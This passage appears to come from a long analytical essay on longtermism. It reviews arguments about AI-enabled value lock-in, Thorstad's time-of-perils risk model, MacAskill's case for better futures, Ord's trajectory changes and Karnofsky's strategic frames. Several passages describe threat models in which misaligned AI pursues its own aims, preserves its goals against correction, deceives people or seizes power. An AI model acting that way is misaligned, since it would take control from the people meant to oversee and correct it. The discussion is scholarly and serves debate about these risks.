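The most detailed case that lock-in is possible is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought dates to October 2022. They claim that AI able to do whatever people can do would make lock-in technically feasible, because such AI would solve three problems that no ruler has yet solved. They don't claim that lock-in is likely or desirable.

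One obstacle to making choices last is that laws are vague, and each generation reads them differently. Computers can copy data exactly and check the copies against each other. As a made-up example, suppose an institution stores its goals on 11 computers, and each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year, the computers compare copies and restore the version that most of them share. The institution loses its goals only if at least six copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 2 quadrillion per year, and still below one in a million over a billion years.

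An institution also needs someone to carry out its instructions, and human officials have aims of their own. It could instead test one AI system until it was confident the system was loyal, then run millions of copies as its civil servants, police and soldiers. The copies would never age or retire, and the institution could replace any that began to change with a new copy of the original. If a question came up that the founders had never considered, the institution could run a stored copy of a mind that understood what they wanted and ask it, much as American judges could ask James Madison what he meant if he were still alive.

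Finally, the institution has to be too strong to overthrow. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The part about storage is convincing because it relies on methods that engineers already use. The part about loyalty is weaker. Comparing copies protects against independent accidents, but copies of one AI system share its flaws, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave may make them all misbehave at once. The argument also depends on people being able to build AI that reliably shares their goals. If they can't, the AI could use the same methods to preserve its own goals.

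### What could still undo it

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He gives several reasons why no emperor or dictator has ever managed to stop a society from changing, and thinks technology could remove most of them. Rulers die, and a lot changes when they hand over power. New generations replace old ones. Governments can't watch everyone, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Most modern governments also want to improve their societies rather than preserve them as they are, though they may lose interest once there is little left to improve.

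A society of digital people could escape all of this. Digital people would not have to age, and whoever controlled their computers could monitor everything they did. The controller could even program their world to reset itself whenever something important changed. Karnofsky finds this scary.

Karnofsky is less sure that technology would end competition. A government with total control at home can still lose a war, and he reports that a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, emphasised this point in a critique of his series. He suggests three ways the threat might disappear. Whoever develops PASTA a few months before everyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and take control of the world. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or space settlements might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

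Any of these could happen, but none is well supported. The huge lead requires an intelligence explosion, and the evidence doesn't settle whether there will be one. A treaty would have to hold between powers thousands of light years apart, each with millions of years to prepare an attack. Even if competition continued, the future might be predictable. Karnofsky thinks competition could fill the galaxy with the most ambitious, hardworking and aggressive beings, even if nobody wanted that.

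Learning may also change what a society values, and a society that refuses to learn may fall behind one that doesn't. Even an institution that obeyed its founders perfectly would have to apply their old goals to new things, and could produce results they would have hated. If they told it to protect human freedom, for example, it would eventually have to decide whether a digital person is human and whether someone whose mind it can edit is free.

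Natural disasters are a smaller threat to a civilization spread over many stars. Aliens could be a larger one, although Karnofsky notes that there is no sign of any.

He also argues that the more time passes, the more likely lock-in is to have happened, because an open society can choose it at any point but may never be able to undo it. If an open society had a 1% chance of choosing lock-in each century and could never go back, it would have less than a 1% chance of staying open for 500 centuries. If lock-in really is irreversible, this is a good reason to expect it eventually, but in the same example the chance that it happens this century is only 1%. Karnofsky replies that digital people might run so much faster than humans that a very long history could fit into the decades before 2100.

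Karnofsky thinks most of his argument holds even if lock-in turns out to be impossible, because this could still be the most important century for humans as they are now. But a longtermist needs to know whether our influence would last. Karnofsky also argues, more ambitiously, that if this century determines whether the future is locked in, ruled by competition, or truly open, that would be the most important thing ever to happen, even if the result is an open future. But the future would stay open only if something permanent stopped every later generation from closing it.

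### How long values have lasted so far

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses ancient China as an example of how a set of values can win and then endure. For several centuries, Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for rulers' support. When the Qin king unified China in 221 BC, his government enforced Legalism, which favoured harsh laws and a powerful state. According to traditional accounts, the government also burned the books of rival schools. The Qin dynasty soon fell, and the Han dynasty that followed came to favour Confucianism, which remained central to Chinese government, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century.

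The more forceful attempt failed almost at once, while the other lasted about two thousand years, and it's hard to see how anyone alive at the time could have known which would last. Confucianism also changed over that time. More than a thousand years after the Han adopted it, Song dynasty scholars reinterpreted it so thoroughly that historians call the result Neo-Confucianism.

MacAskill's other main case is the abolition of slavery, which had existed in many of the world's societies for thousands of years. Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he argues that abolition wasn't an inevitable result of economic progress. He thinks it depended heavily on a campaign started by a small group of people, many of them Quakers, and that without them a rich industrial world might still have slaves. If he is right, a few people can make lasting changes to values. Historians who give more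 weight to economic change, or to revolts by enslaved people, would expect slavery to have ended anyway. No experiment can settle which view is right, and two centuries is a short time to judge whether abolition will last, given how long slavery existed.

Economists have looked for persistence more systematically by comparing places. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) found that where people's ancestors farmed with ploughs, which favoured men's strength, fewer women work outside the home today. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found that German towns whose residents murdered Jews during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s, nearly 600 years later.

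In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly showed that studies of this kind can easily mislead. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so any two things that vary from north to south will seem related even if neither affects the other. He took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the random numbers commonly explained the modern outcome better than the actual historical cause did.

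This doesn't refute all of the findings. The plough study found the same pattern among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but whose ancestors farmed differently. That supports the finding, although their parents' home countries have neighbours too, so the same objection may apply. Voigtländer and Voth found that the link weakened or disappeared in trading cities and fast-growing towns, which suggests that old attitudes last best where few newcomers arrive.

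Even if all these studies are right, they show effects that last only for centuries. A tradition with an even chance of surviving each period of 2,000 years would have a 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰ chance of lasting a million years, or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. We also remember Confucianism partly because it survived, while most of its rivals disappeared. History gives some reason to think people can influence the next thousand years, but the case for millions of years depends almost entirely on AI removing the causes of change that have ended every earlier attempt.

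### The value of surviving one century

People who work to prevent extinction often say that the stakes are astronomical because the future could be so long. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this doesn't follow if the risk stays high. David Thorstad is a philosopher, and he builds on a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. We have a 1 − r chance of getting through this century, a (1 − r)² chance of getting through the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is then:

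v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. If f is 0.1, a risk of 20% falls to 18%. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, which here is 2 percentage points. If we do survive, we get the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it:

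v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

Multiplying the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth gives the value of the work:

(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether that risk is 20% or 0.2%, and removing all of it is worth one century. When the risk is higher, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by more, but there is also less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

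A tenth of everything good that happens to everyone in a century is still a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction may be very worthwhile. But most projects reduce the risk by far less than a tenth. A project that reduces it by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of the century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Thorstad's results get worse for pessimists if we measure risk reductions in percentage points. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% is worth half a century, while cutting it from 20% to 19% is worth only a twentieth of one. Making the reduction permanent helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 90% in every future century is worth just 45 centuries.

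The picture changes completely if this is a time of perils. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century once the danger has passed, the safe future is worth about 10,000 centuries. A cut in this century's risk is then worth a little more than

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future)

where N is the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to remove a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% until the danger passes. The answers are in centuries:

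| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.)

Besides falling a lot, the danger has to fall soon. *High risk, low reward*, the later journal version of the paper, compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so it makes sense for her to do almost anything to survive until Monday. The other will be safe after a year, but he will almost certainly die before then whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has.

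### If later centuries are worth far more

The model treats every century as equally valuable, which Thorstad agrees is unrealistic, so he also tried letting value grow. With a risk of 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century if value rises in proportion to time, 4.5 centuries if it rises with the square of time, and 60.5 if it rises with the cube. In all three cases, high risk still severely limits the value of reducing it.

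A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks growth probably wouldn't follow this pattern, because a civilization that set out to gather resources might expand extremely fast and then run out of places to go. The commenter estimates that a century could eventually be worth at least a billion times as much as this one, based on how little of the sun's energy we use. Thorstad replied that he hadn't modelled a rapid rise followed by a plateau, and encouraged the commenter to try it.

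Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century forever, but every later century is worth a thousand times as much as this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 2 percentage points to our chance of reaching a future with an expected value of 4,000 present centuries, so the reduction is worth about 80 present centuries. If later centuries are worth a billion times as much as this one, the reduction is worth about 80 million. So reducing the risk could have astronomical value even without a time of perils.

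This seems to be the best objection to the model, and it matters most to people who expect explosive growth this century. People can ignore it if they expect growth to stay slow, or if they doubt that a billion times as much energy would make life a billion times as good.

### How surprising a fall in risk would be

Critics also dispute how sceptical we should be of a time of perils before looking at the reasons for one. The risk can't have been near 20% a century for most of the last 2,000 centuries, or we wouldn't be here. If it is that high now, it must have risen sharply, and it could either stay high or fall again. Another commenter in the same discussion saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. People face plenty of dangers that rise and then pass, such as infections, but almost none that stay at one in four period after period.

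A reply in the thread pointed out that Thorstad doubts a more specific claim, that there will be a *short* dangerous period followed by *very low* risk. The risk might instead rise and fall, or change randomly as new technologies arrive. The commenter accepted this and estimated that, before any evidence, someone could be 90% to 99.9% confident that there is no such period.

Even then, the stakes could be high. Suppose you give a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and otherwise expect the risk to stay at 20% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as in the simple model. If you lower that chance to 0.1%, it is worth about a quarter of a century. The conclusion depends uncomfortably on exactly how unlikely you think a time of perils is.

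*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a constant extinction risk of 0.01% per century would make surviving that long practically impossible. For just a 1% chance, the risk would have to average about one in two million per century. Anyone who agrees with Beckstead therefore thinks there is a fair chance that the risk will fall enormously. Thorstad replied to a similar point on the EA Forum that this could well be true, but that someone needs to explain why the risk would fall.

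### Reasons for the risk to fall

Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the working paper and, more cautiously, "not well supported" in the journal version. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. He argues that since technology will become more powerful, we should expect the risk to rise unless people get much better at managing it. The risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to go from 20% to 0.01%.

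**Settling space.** If ten settlements each had a 20% chance of being destroyed in a century, and these disasters were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. Asteroids and volcanoes would strike settlements independently, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only about one in 10,000. The larger risks, from AI and engineered diseases, could spread between planets. Settlements around other stars would be far enough apart to have years of warning, but Thorstad expects it to take many millennia to settle them. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would be very unlikely to survive that long.

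**Growing wiser.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will acquire wisdom to match its power. Ord compares humanity to a young person who can still learn patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad mainly objects that neither explains how this would happen or how far it would reduce the risk. He takes unity as an example. China and India each contain over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would care about fewer than seven times as many people as either does. Even compared with a country with 5%, it would care about only 20 times as many people, so preventing extinction would matter 20 times as much to it, far short of the change that pessimists need.

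That argument overlooks the possibility that safety turns out to be cheap, in which case a government that cares 20 times as much might reduce the risk by much more than a factor of 20. The first EA Forum commenter notes that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times rarer. But engineers usually do this by studying past failures, and nobody would be left to study human extinction.

**Growing richer.** Thorstad considers this among the best arguments. It comes from a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who divides the economy into a part that makes things to consume and a part that makes people safer. In his model:

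risk = constant × (consumption)ᵋ ÷ (safety)ᵝ

If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk and doubling safety halves it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. A sensible society would therefore move a growing share of its workers and scientists into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that, under certain conditions, the risk may rise for a while but then falls towards zero, quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

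Thorstad has two doubts. One is that the biggest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and safety research can itself produce dangerous technology. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such a machine would probably be a mistake. The other is that real societies don't spend their money in the best way. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent extinction, so each would rather let others pay.

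*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds a reason to expect societies to spend too little on preventing extinction when the risk is greatest. People who know they will die may still save for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. When the risk of extinction rises, people therefore care less about the long run and so are less willing to pay to reduce the risk. The paper proposes binding international agreements as a remedy, but an impatient society may also be slow to negotiate them.

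**Protective AI.** Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of one entity that can manage all the other risks. He sets this aside because it would take too long to assess. That's reasonable for a single paper, but it omits the argument many of his opponents rely on most. They expect superintelligent AI within decades, and if it made the world safe this century, there would be only one dangerous century. Under Thorstad's formula, removing a tenth of the risk would then be worth about 200 centuries.

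AI could also make the world safer without ruling anyone, by designing vaccines, detecting new diseases early or checking that countries keep to their treaties. This would be less frightening, but it works only if AI helps defenders more than attackers, and nobody knows whether it will.

A single controlling AI would give more reliable protection, but it would have to keep the same goals for thousands of centuries and remain too strong to overthrow, which are the conditions for lock-in. Anyone who counts on such an AI to keep the risk at 0.01% therefore has to answer the same objections about shared flaws, rivals and changing interpretations. The AI's goals would also have to be good before it took control.

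## What a focus on catastrophe leaves out

If the world changes as much as Karnofsky expects, people will have to decide who commands the new AI systems, what rights digital people have, who may claim other planets and whose values spread. They will face these decisions even if humanity gets through this century without going extinct or losing control to AI, and they could make all of them badly without anyone dying. People who think only about preventing disaster may neglect such choices.

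Karnofsky raised this worry in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that many arguments in effective altruism focus on whether humanity goes extinct, and he agreed that extinction would be very bad. But if people are about to start a civilization that could fill the galaxy, "this is our chance to shape what it is", and he wanted more discussion of what kind of world to build. When the interviewer suggested working on rules for the treatment of digital people, he agreed that the subject had received very little attention. If humanity survives, whoever runs a digital person's surroundings could manipulate or torture them, but a well-run digital world could do away with ageing, disease and violence.

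Karnofsky claims only that such questions deserve more thought than they get. MacAskill has since made the stronger claim that improving the future we'll have if we survive is about as important as making sure we survive.

### Caution and competition

In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky describes four ways the world could pass from today's humans to AI systems or digital people. From worst to best, they are:

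- *Misaligned AI.* AI systems end up with aims of their own and pursue them across space. They push humans aside, or kill them if they get in the way.
- *Adversarial technological maturity.* People keep control of AI, but rival countries or groups multiply and expand as fast as they can because they fear each other. They may go to war, or one person and their copies may end up ruling much of the galaxy for good.
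- *Negotiation and governance.* Countries agree on limits in advance. Each might be allowed to create a certain number of digital people, with legal protections, in its own region of space.
- *Reflection.* The world puts off every irreversible step while people work out together what they want. Toby Ord calls this the Long Reflection.

Someone who cared only about keeping AI under control would be equally happy with the last three. Karnofsky thinks they differ enormously, and that the second could even be worse than the first if power went to people who deliberately cause suffering.

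He then contrasts two frames for deciding what to do. In the *caution* frame, the main danger is that people develop something like PASTA too fast and too carelessly. On this view, countries should build trust, investors should stop putting so much money into AI, and companies should think harder before publishing or scaling up their research. In the *competition* frame, who develops it first matters most, because that government or company may make many of the crucial decisions. Someone who takes this view might try to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or help a company whose leaders seem wise.

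The two frames often lead to opposite recommendations, but not always. For example, a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it gains a big enough lead to slow down later.

Which frame is better depends heavily on *alignment*, the problem of building AI that reliably does what its makers intend. The character of whoever wins the race to build AI matters a great deal if alignment is easy, but it hardly matters who wins if alignment is so hard that nobody can control the AI. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

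Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but expects most people to overrate competition. He thinks helping the good guys win is more exciting than avoiding a mistake that would hurt everyone, that people are too confident about who the good guys are, and that speeding up AI pays well. In a later post on Cold Takes, he imagines persuading a friend that AI could be tremendously powerful, but not yet that everyone could lose, and the friend sets out to help the right country build it first.

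The two best outcomes on his earlier list both depend on countries cooperating, and he may have become less hopeful about that since. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 when he was working at Anthropic, he said the AI race is not a coordination problem and gave roughly even odds that things go well even if people stay reckless.

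Neither frame makes anyone ask what kind of world to build. People who want to slow down still have to say what the extra time is for, and people who want a good government to win have to say what it should do next. One of Karnofsky's open questions is what specific actions we should hope a government or company takes once AI lets it speed up science dramatically. He also found little discussion of how a period of reflection would work, although details such as which digital people come first could matter enormously.

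### Two points against seventy-two

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first in a series of essays, separates *surviving* from *flourishing*. To survive is to avoid catastrophes such as extinction or a permanent AI takeover in the near term. Flourishing is how good the future is if we do survive. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, put the two together in a simple model:

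expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability that we survive this century. F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a percentage of the best future we could feasibly reach. In the model, a future in which we don't survive is worth roughly nothing.

In MacAskill's example, S is 80% and F is 10%, figures he says are close to what he believes. The future is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points out of 100. If we made survival certain, it would be worth 10 points, a gain of 2. If we left the risk alone but made sure that any surviving future was the best possible, it would be worth 80 points, a gain of 72. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

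The ratio changes a lot with the starting numbers:

| Chance of survival | Value of a surviving future | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best surviving future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.4 |

The first three rows use MacAskill's numbers. The last two use more optimistic assumptions about the future, and in the final row, survival is the bigger problem.

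This comparison covers only the *scale* of the two problems, not how much of either anyone could solve, and nobody knows how to raise F to 100%. Suppose a charity could spend its money on removing a tenth of the risk to survival, which is worth 0.2 points. Spending the money on flourishing would do as much good if it raised F by a quarter of a percentage point, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Even a quarter of a percent of the best possible future is an immense amount of good, though, and we have very little idea what would bring it about. MacAskill considers this difficulty the strongest argument against his view, so he says only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value.

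Improving our odds of survival also makes it more worthwhile to improve the future, and vice versa. A 10-point rise in F adds 8 points if we have an 80% chance of surviving, but only 5 if we have a 50% chance.

### How good is a good future?

MacAskill's low figure for F may be the hardest part to accept. He argues that the best futures are a narrow target, and that people in the future probably won't aim for it. The target could be narrow if different parts of a future's value multiply. In a made-up example, a civilization scores 63% on each of five things, such as how well its members live and whom it treats fairly. Multiplying the scores gives a total of 0.63⁵, or about 10%. Averaging them gives 63%, which lowers the ratio in MacAskill's comparison from 36 to about 2.3.

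He also imagines what most people would call a utopia, a rich society like ours without its worst flaws. He thinks the gap between that society and the present may be tiny compared with the gap between that society and the best we could do. Many people would disagree. Someone who thinks a world of healthy, free and happy people is nearly as good as a world can be, and who expects to get such a world, should set F much higher and would have good reason to concentrate on survival. Better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what makes a future good.

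Another of MacAskill's arguments doesn't depend on F being so low. He says that a world which needs saving from extinction is more likely than average to be badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 95% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 15%, or a badly run one, with a 65% chance and a future worth 5%. The average chance of survival is 80%, and surviving futures are worth 10.9% on average. Certain survival would seem to add about 2.2 points based on these averages, but it adds only 1.25, because most of the extra survival happens in the badly run world.

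### Ways to change a trajectory

A *trajectory change* is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that civilization survives. In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* (2023), Toby Ord compares several such changes with preventing extinction. He draws humanity's future as a curve that shows how much value there is at each time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Extinction cuts the curve off. Apart from preventing that, he considers four ways to change its shape:

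- An *advancement* makes everything happen earlier by a fixed amount, such as a year.
- A *speed-up* makes everything happen faster by a constant factor.
- A *gain* raises the curve by the same amount at every time.
- An *enhancement* raises it by the same percentage at every time.

Suppose the future lasts 10,000 centuries and each is worth 10 units, for a total of 100,000. A gain of 0.1 units per century adds 1,000 units, and so does an enhancement of 1%. If each century is worth 1,000 units instead, the gain still adds 1,000 units, but the enhancement adds 100,000. Protecting something of fixed value, such as an ancient forest, would be like a gain. Improving the values that guide how a growing civilization uses all its resources would be more like an enhancement, so it matters more the larger the future is.

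An advancement of one century is worth much less. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of some natural limit, the advancement adds one more century at the level reached by the end, or 10 units in the example. If it also brings the end forward by a century, it adds nothing. A speed-up can even reduce the total if it also makes the end come sooner.

An AI-driven growth explosion would be a speed-up, and Ord's analysis suggests that speeding up progress may matter little in the very long run compared with improving its direction. But the large estimates for gains and enhancements rest on the assumption that a change lasts for the whole future.

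### Problems that alignment would leave

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree that the outcome depends almost entirely on alignment. People who hold that view expect AI to take over if alignment fails and to be able to solve our other problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a wider range of *grand challenges*. A development counts as one if how we handle it could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate painless extinction and a civilization in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. One of their examples is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources, though that loss would hardly end humanity's potential.

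"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" includes AI takeover and new weapons in its list of catastrophic and other challenges. It also lists the concentration of power, value lock-in, digital minds, space, competitive pressure, damage to public reasoning, the risk of wasting the benefits of abundance, and problems that nobody has thought of yet.

AI could give rulers soldiers and officials who never disobey. It could also concentrate economic power if growth accelerates. With steady growth, a country that is always ten years ahead of another stays richer by the same factor, but with accelerating growth that factor increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's size at time t is e^(t²). A country one period ahead has an economy of size e^((t+1)²), which is e^(2t+1) times as large. That ratio is about 20 at time 1 and about 150 at time 2, although both countries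 are on the same growth path.

**Space.** A country could gain the same kind of lead without attacking anyone. Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light, so the first country to build large-scale industry in space could soon dwarf the rest. Russia still benefits from the land it gained between the mid-1500s and 1900, when better military technology helped it increase its territory fifty-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the sun's output. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first might keep them. This is very speculative, but a treaty would be much easier to negotiate before anyone can launch the probes.

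**Digital minds.** Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, could be conscious, and companies have reasons to mislead us about it. They can sell AI companions that seem to have feelings, and they can avoid awkward obligations by training AI to deny having any. If digital minds do matter morally, giving each copy a vote would hand most political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. Giving them more freedom could make an AI takeover easier, but it could also make one less likely, because an AI that can pursue its aims openly has less reason to deceive people or seize power. Even people who work only on preventing takeover would therefore have to think about AI rights.

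**Values and reasoning.** Companies could use AI to argue for almost any falsehood, and people might respond by refusing to listen to good arguments too. But AI could also help people think. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Someone must also decide what AI should be aligned with. If an AI system is instructed to obey both the president and the constitution, its makers need to decide in advance what it does when the two conflict.

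MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of this can wait. Nanotechnology, for example, will probably arrive late enough for AI to help us manage it. But agreements to share power probably have to come early, because a country that has already won has little reason to share. While neither knows who will win, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree to share.

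This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks aligned AI would solve everything, because aligned AI would still obey somebody. It's less helpful for deciding how much work each problem deserves. A small field that takes on ten problems may make little progress on any of them, and most of these problems become urgent only if there is an intelligence explosion.

### Talking about the benefits first

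Some people focus mainly on how the change could benefit us. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) is a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave to economists, bankers and policymakers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He used "the singularity" to mean a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up.

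Clark said this would bring "great wealth and potentially great peril", but that he would concentrate on the benefits and how to share them. He thought AI could reverse the trend of new ideas getting harder to find, and pointed to recent work in which AI systems had helped with famous mathematical problems, designed viruses and run laboratory equipment. He expected people to be healthier and to have more time with those they love. He acknowledged that the skills that make AI good at writing software also make it good at cyberattacks, and promised to write more about the risks in later issues of his newsletter.

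Clark's examples are evidence that AI can contribute to science, but they don't show that science as a whole has sped up. He also helps run a company that sells AI, though he acknowledges his own part in what is happening.

The emphasis makes sense for that audience. A finance minister can do little about alignment research but may have a lot of influence over who gets the new wealth. But a focus on benefits can also be narrow. Better health and higher incomes are part of what MacAskill calls a common-sense utopia, and people could have both in a world where one company controlled the armies or mistreated billions of digital minds.

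### A broad definition and a narrower practice

People who work on existential risk can reply that the term already covers more than extinction. Nick Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. His examples include a civilization that stagnates permanently and one that develops advanced technology but uses it in a badly flawed way.

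By this standard, a permanent loss of 90% of the future's possible value would probably be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell use the term more narrowly, for a near-total loss of value. So some of the dispute is about words, and people who use Bostrom's definition can agree that most of MacAskill's concerns are important.

Bostrom's definition still leaves out smaller losses, such as a tyranny that permanently holds 1% of the world's resources. It also concerns what humanity *could* achieve, while MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what it probably *will* achieve. If a worldwide dictatorship could fall to a revolution but almost certainly won't, humanity still has its potential, but its future has lost most of its expected value.

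Bostrom's paper also recommends a rule of thumb called *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Suppose policy A gives a 90% chance of a future worth 60, and policy B gives an 89% chance of one worth 90. If both futures are OK, maxipok favours A, even though A's expected value is 54 and B's is about 80. Bostrom doesn't claim the rule always holds, but people who follow it closely will overlook differences between good futures, even if they define catastrophe broadly.

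There is little evidence about what people work on. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* says that in practice, altruists who care about the future tend to focus on survival. MacAskill expects flourishing to be neglected mainly because nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in a disaster, while few people worry about a pleasant future that falls far short of the best. That is plausible, but it's an argument about motives, and a breakdown of grants and researchers would be much better evidence.

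Even a careful count would depend on how we classified the work. Research on how a small group could use AI to seize power might count as preventing catastrophe or as improving the future, and so might most work on treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI governance has never been only about misalignment, and they think the risk of AI takeover itself gets too little attention. Interest in improving the future also seems to be growing. The EA Forum held a "Better Futures Highlight Week" in April 2026, for which MacAskill reposted the supplement he wrote with Trammell.

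### Reasons to put catastrophe first

Two well-known posts from 2022 argue that people can care about catastrophe without any grand view of history. In *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that if AI or an engineered disease might kill us and everyone we know within decades, we don't need to think about people in the distant future to want to prevent it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argues similarly in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He thinks it is enough to believe that the chance of an existential catastrophe in our lifetimes is at least 1% from AI and at least 0.1% from biology. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths means 80 million expected deaths.

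Karnofsky partly reasons this way. In the 2021 interview, he distinguished "track one" arguments, based on evidence that something enormous may happen soon, from "track two" arguments, based on the idea that the far future is so valuable that even a tiny chance of affecting it should decide what we do. He finds the first kind more convincing. With a track one argument, someone might value preventing an AI catastrophe only 100 times as much as saving everyone alive today and still conclude that it deserves a lot of work.

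Alexander and Nanda's reasoning is a good argument for working to prevent extinction. It also supports trying to prevent a coup by people who control an AI army, since that too would harm everyone alive now. It gives much less support to planning how to divide up distant galaxies. MacAskill agrees that our obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

It's also easier to agree on what counts as a catastrophe than on what a good society looks like. A Catholic, a socialist and a libertarian can all oppose extinction. They can also agree on some other things, such as not letting one person take over the world, but they would probably disagree about the ideal number of digital people.

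Work on catastrophes is also often easier to test. Researchers can check whether an AI system lies about its aims, or whether ultraviolet lamps kill viruses in a crowded room. No experiment can show whether rules for space written today will improve life in a million years. This advantage is smaller for extinction itself, because nobody can run repeated trials of that either. The wide range of answers in Karnofsky's survey suggests that even experts had found no way to settle how dangerous misaligned AI is.

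The most serious danger of trying to improve the future may be that people would use their power to impose their own idea of a good one. We may have moral blind spots as bad as those of educated Europeans in 1600. MacAskill agrees that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He wants to aim for *viatopia*, his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever those turn out to be. Such a society would probably face very little existential risk, contain many competing moral views, make big decisions carefully and keep many possible futures open.

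Viatopia reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to decide which views are heard, how long the discussion lasts and when it has been careful enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to help more responsible politicians and company leaders gain influence, but whoever judges which leaders are responsible may be overconfident, as Karnofsky fears. It seems safer to prevent anyone from gaining total control than to choose who should have it. Rules against seizing power also protect people from a well-meaning group that turns out to be wrong.

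### Losing control slowly

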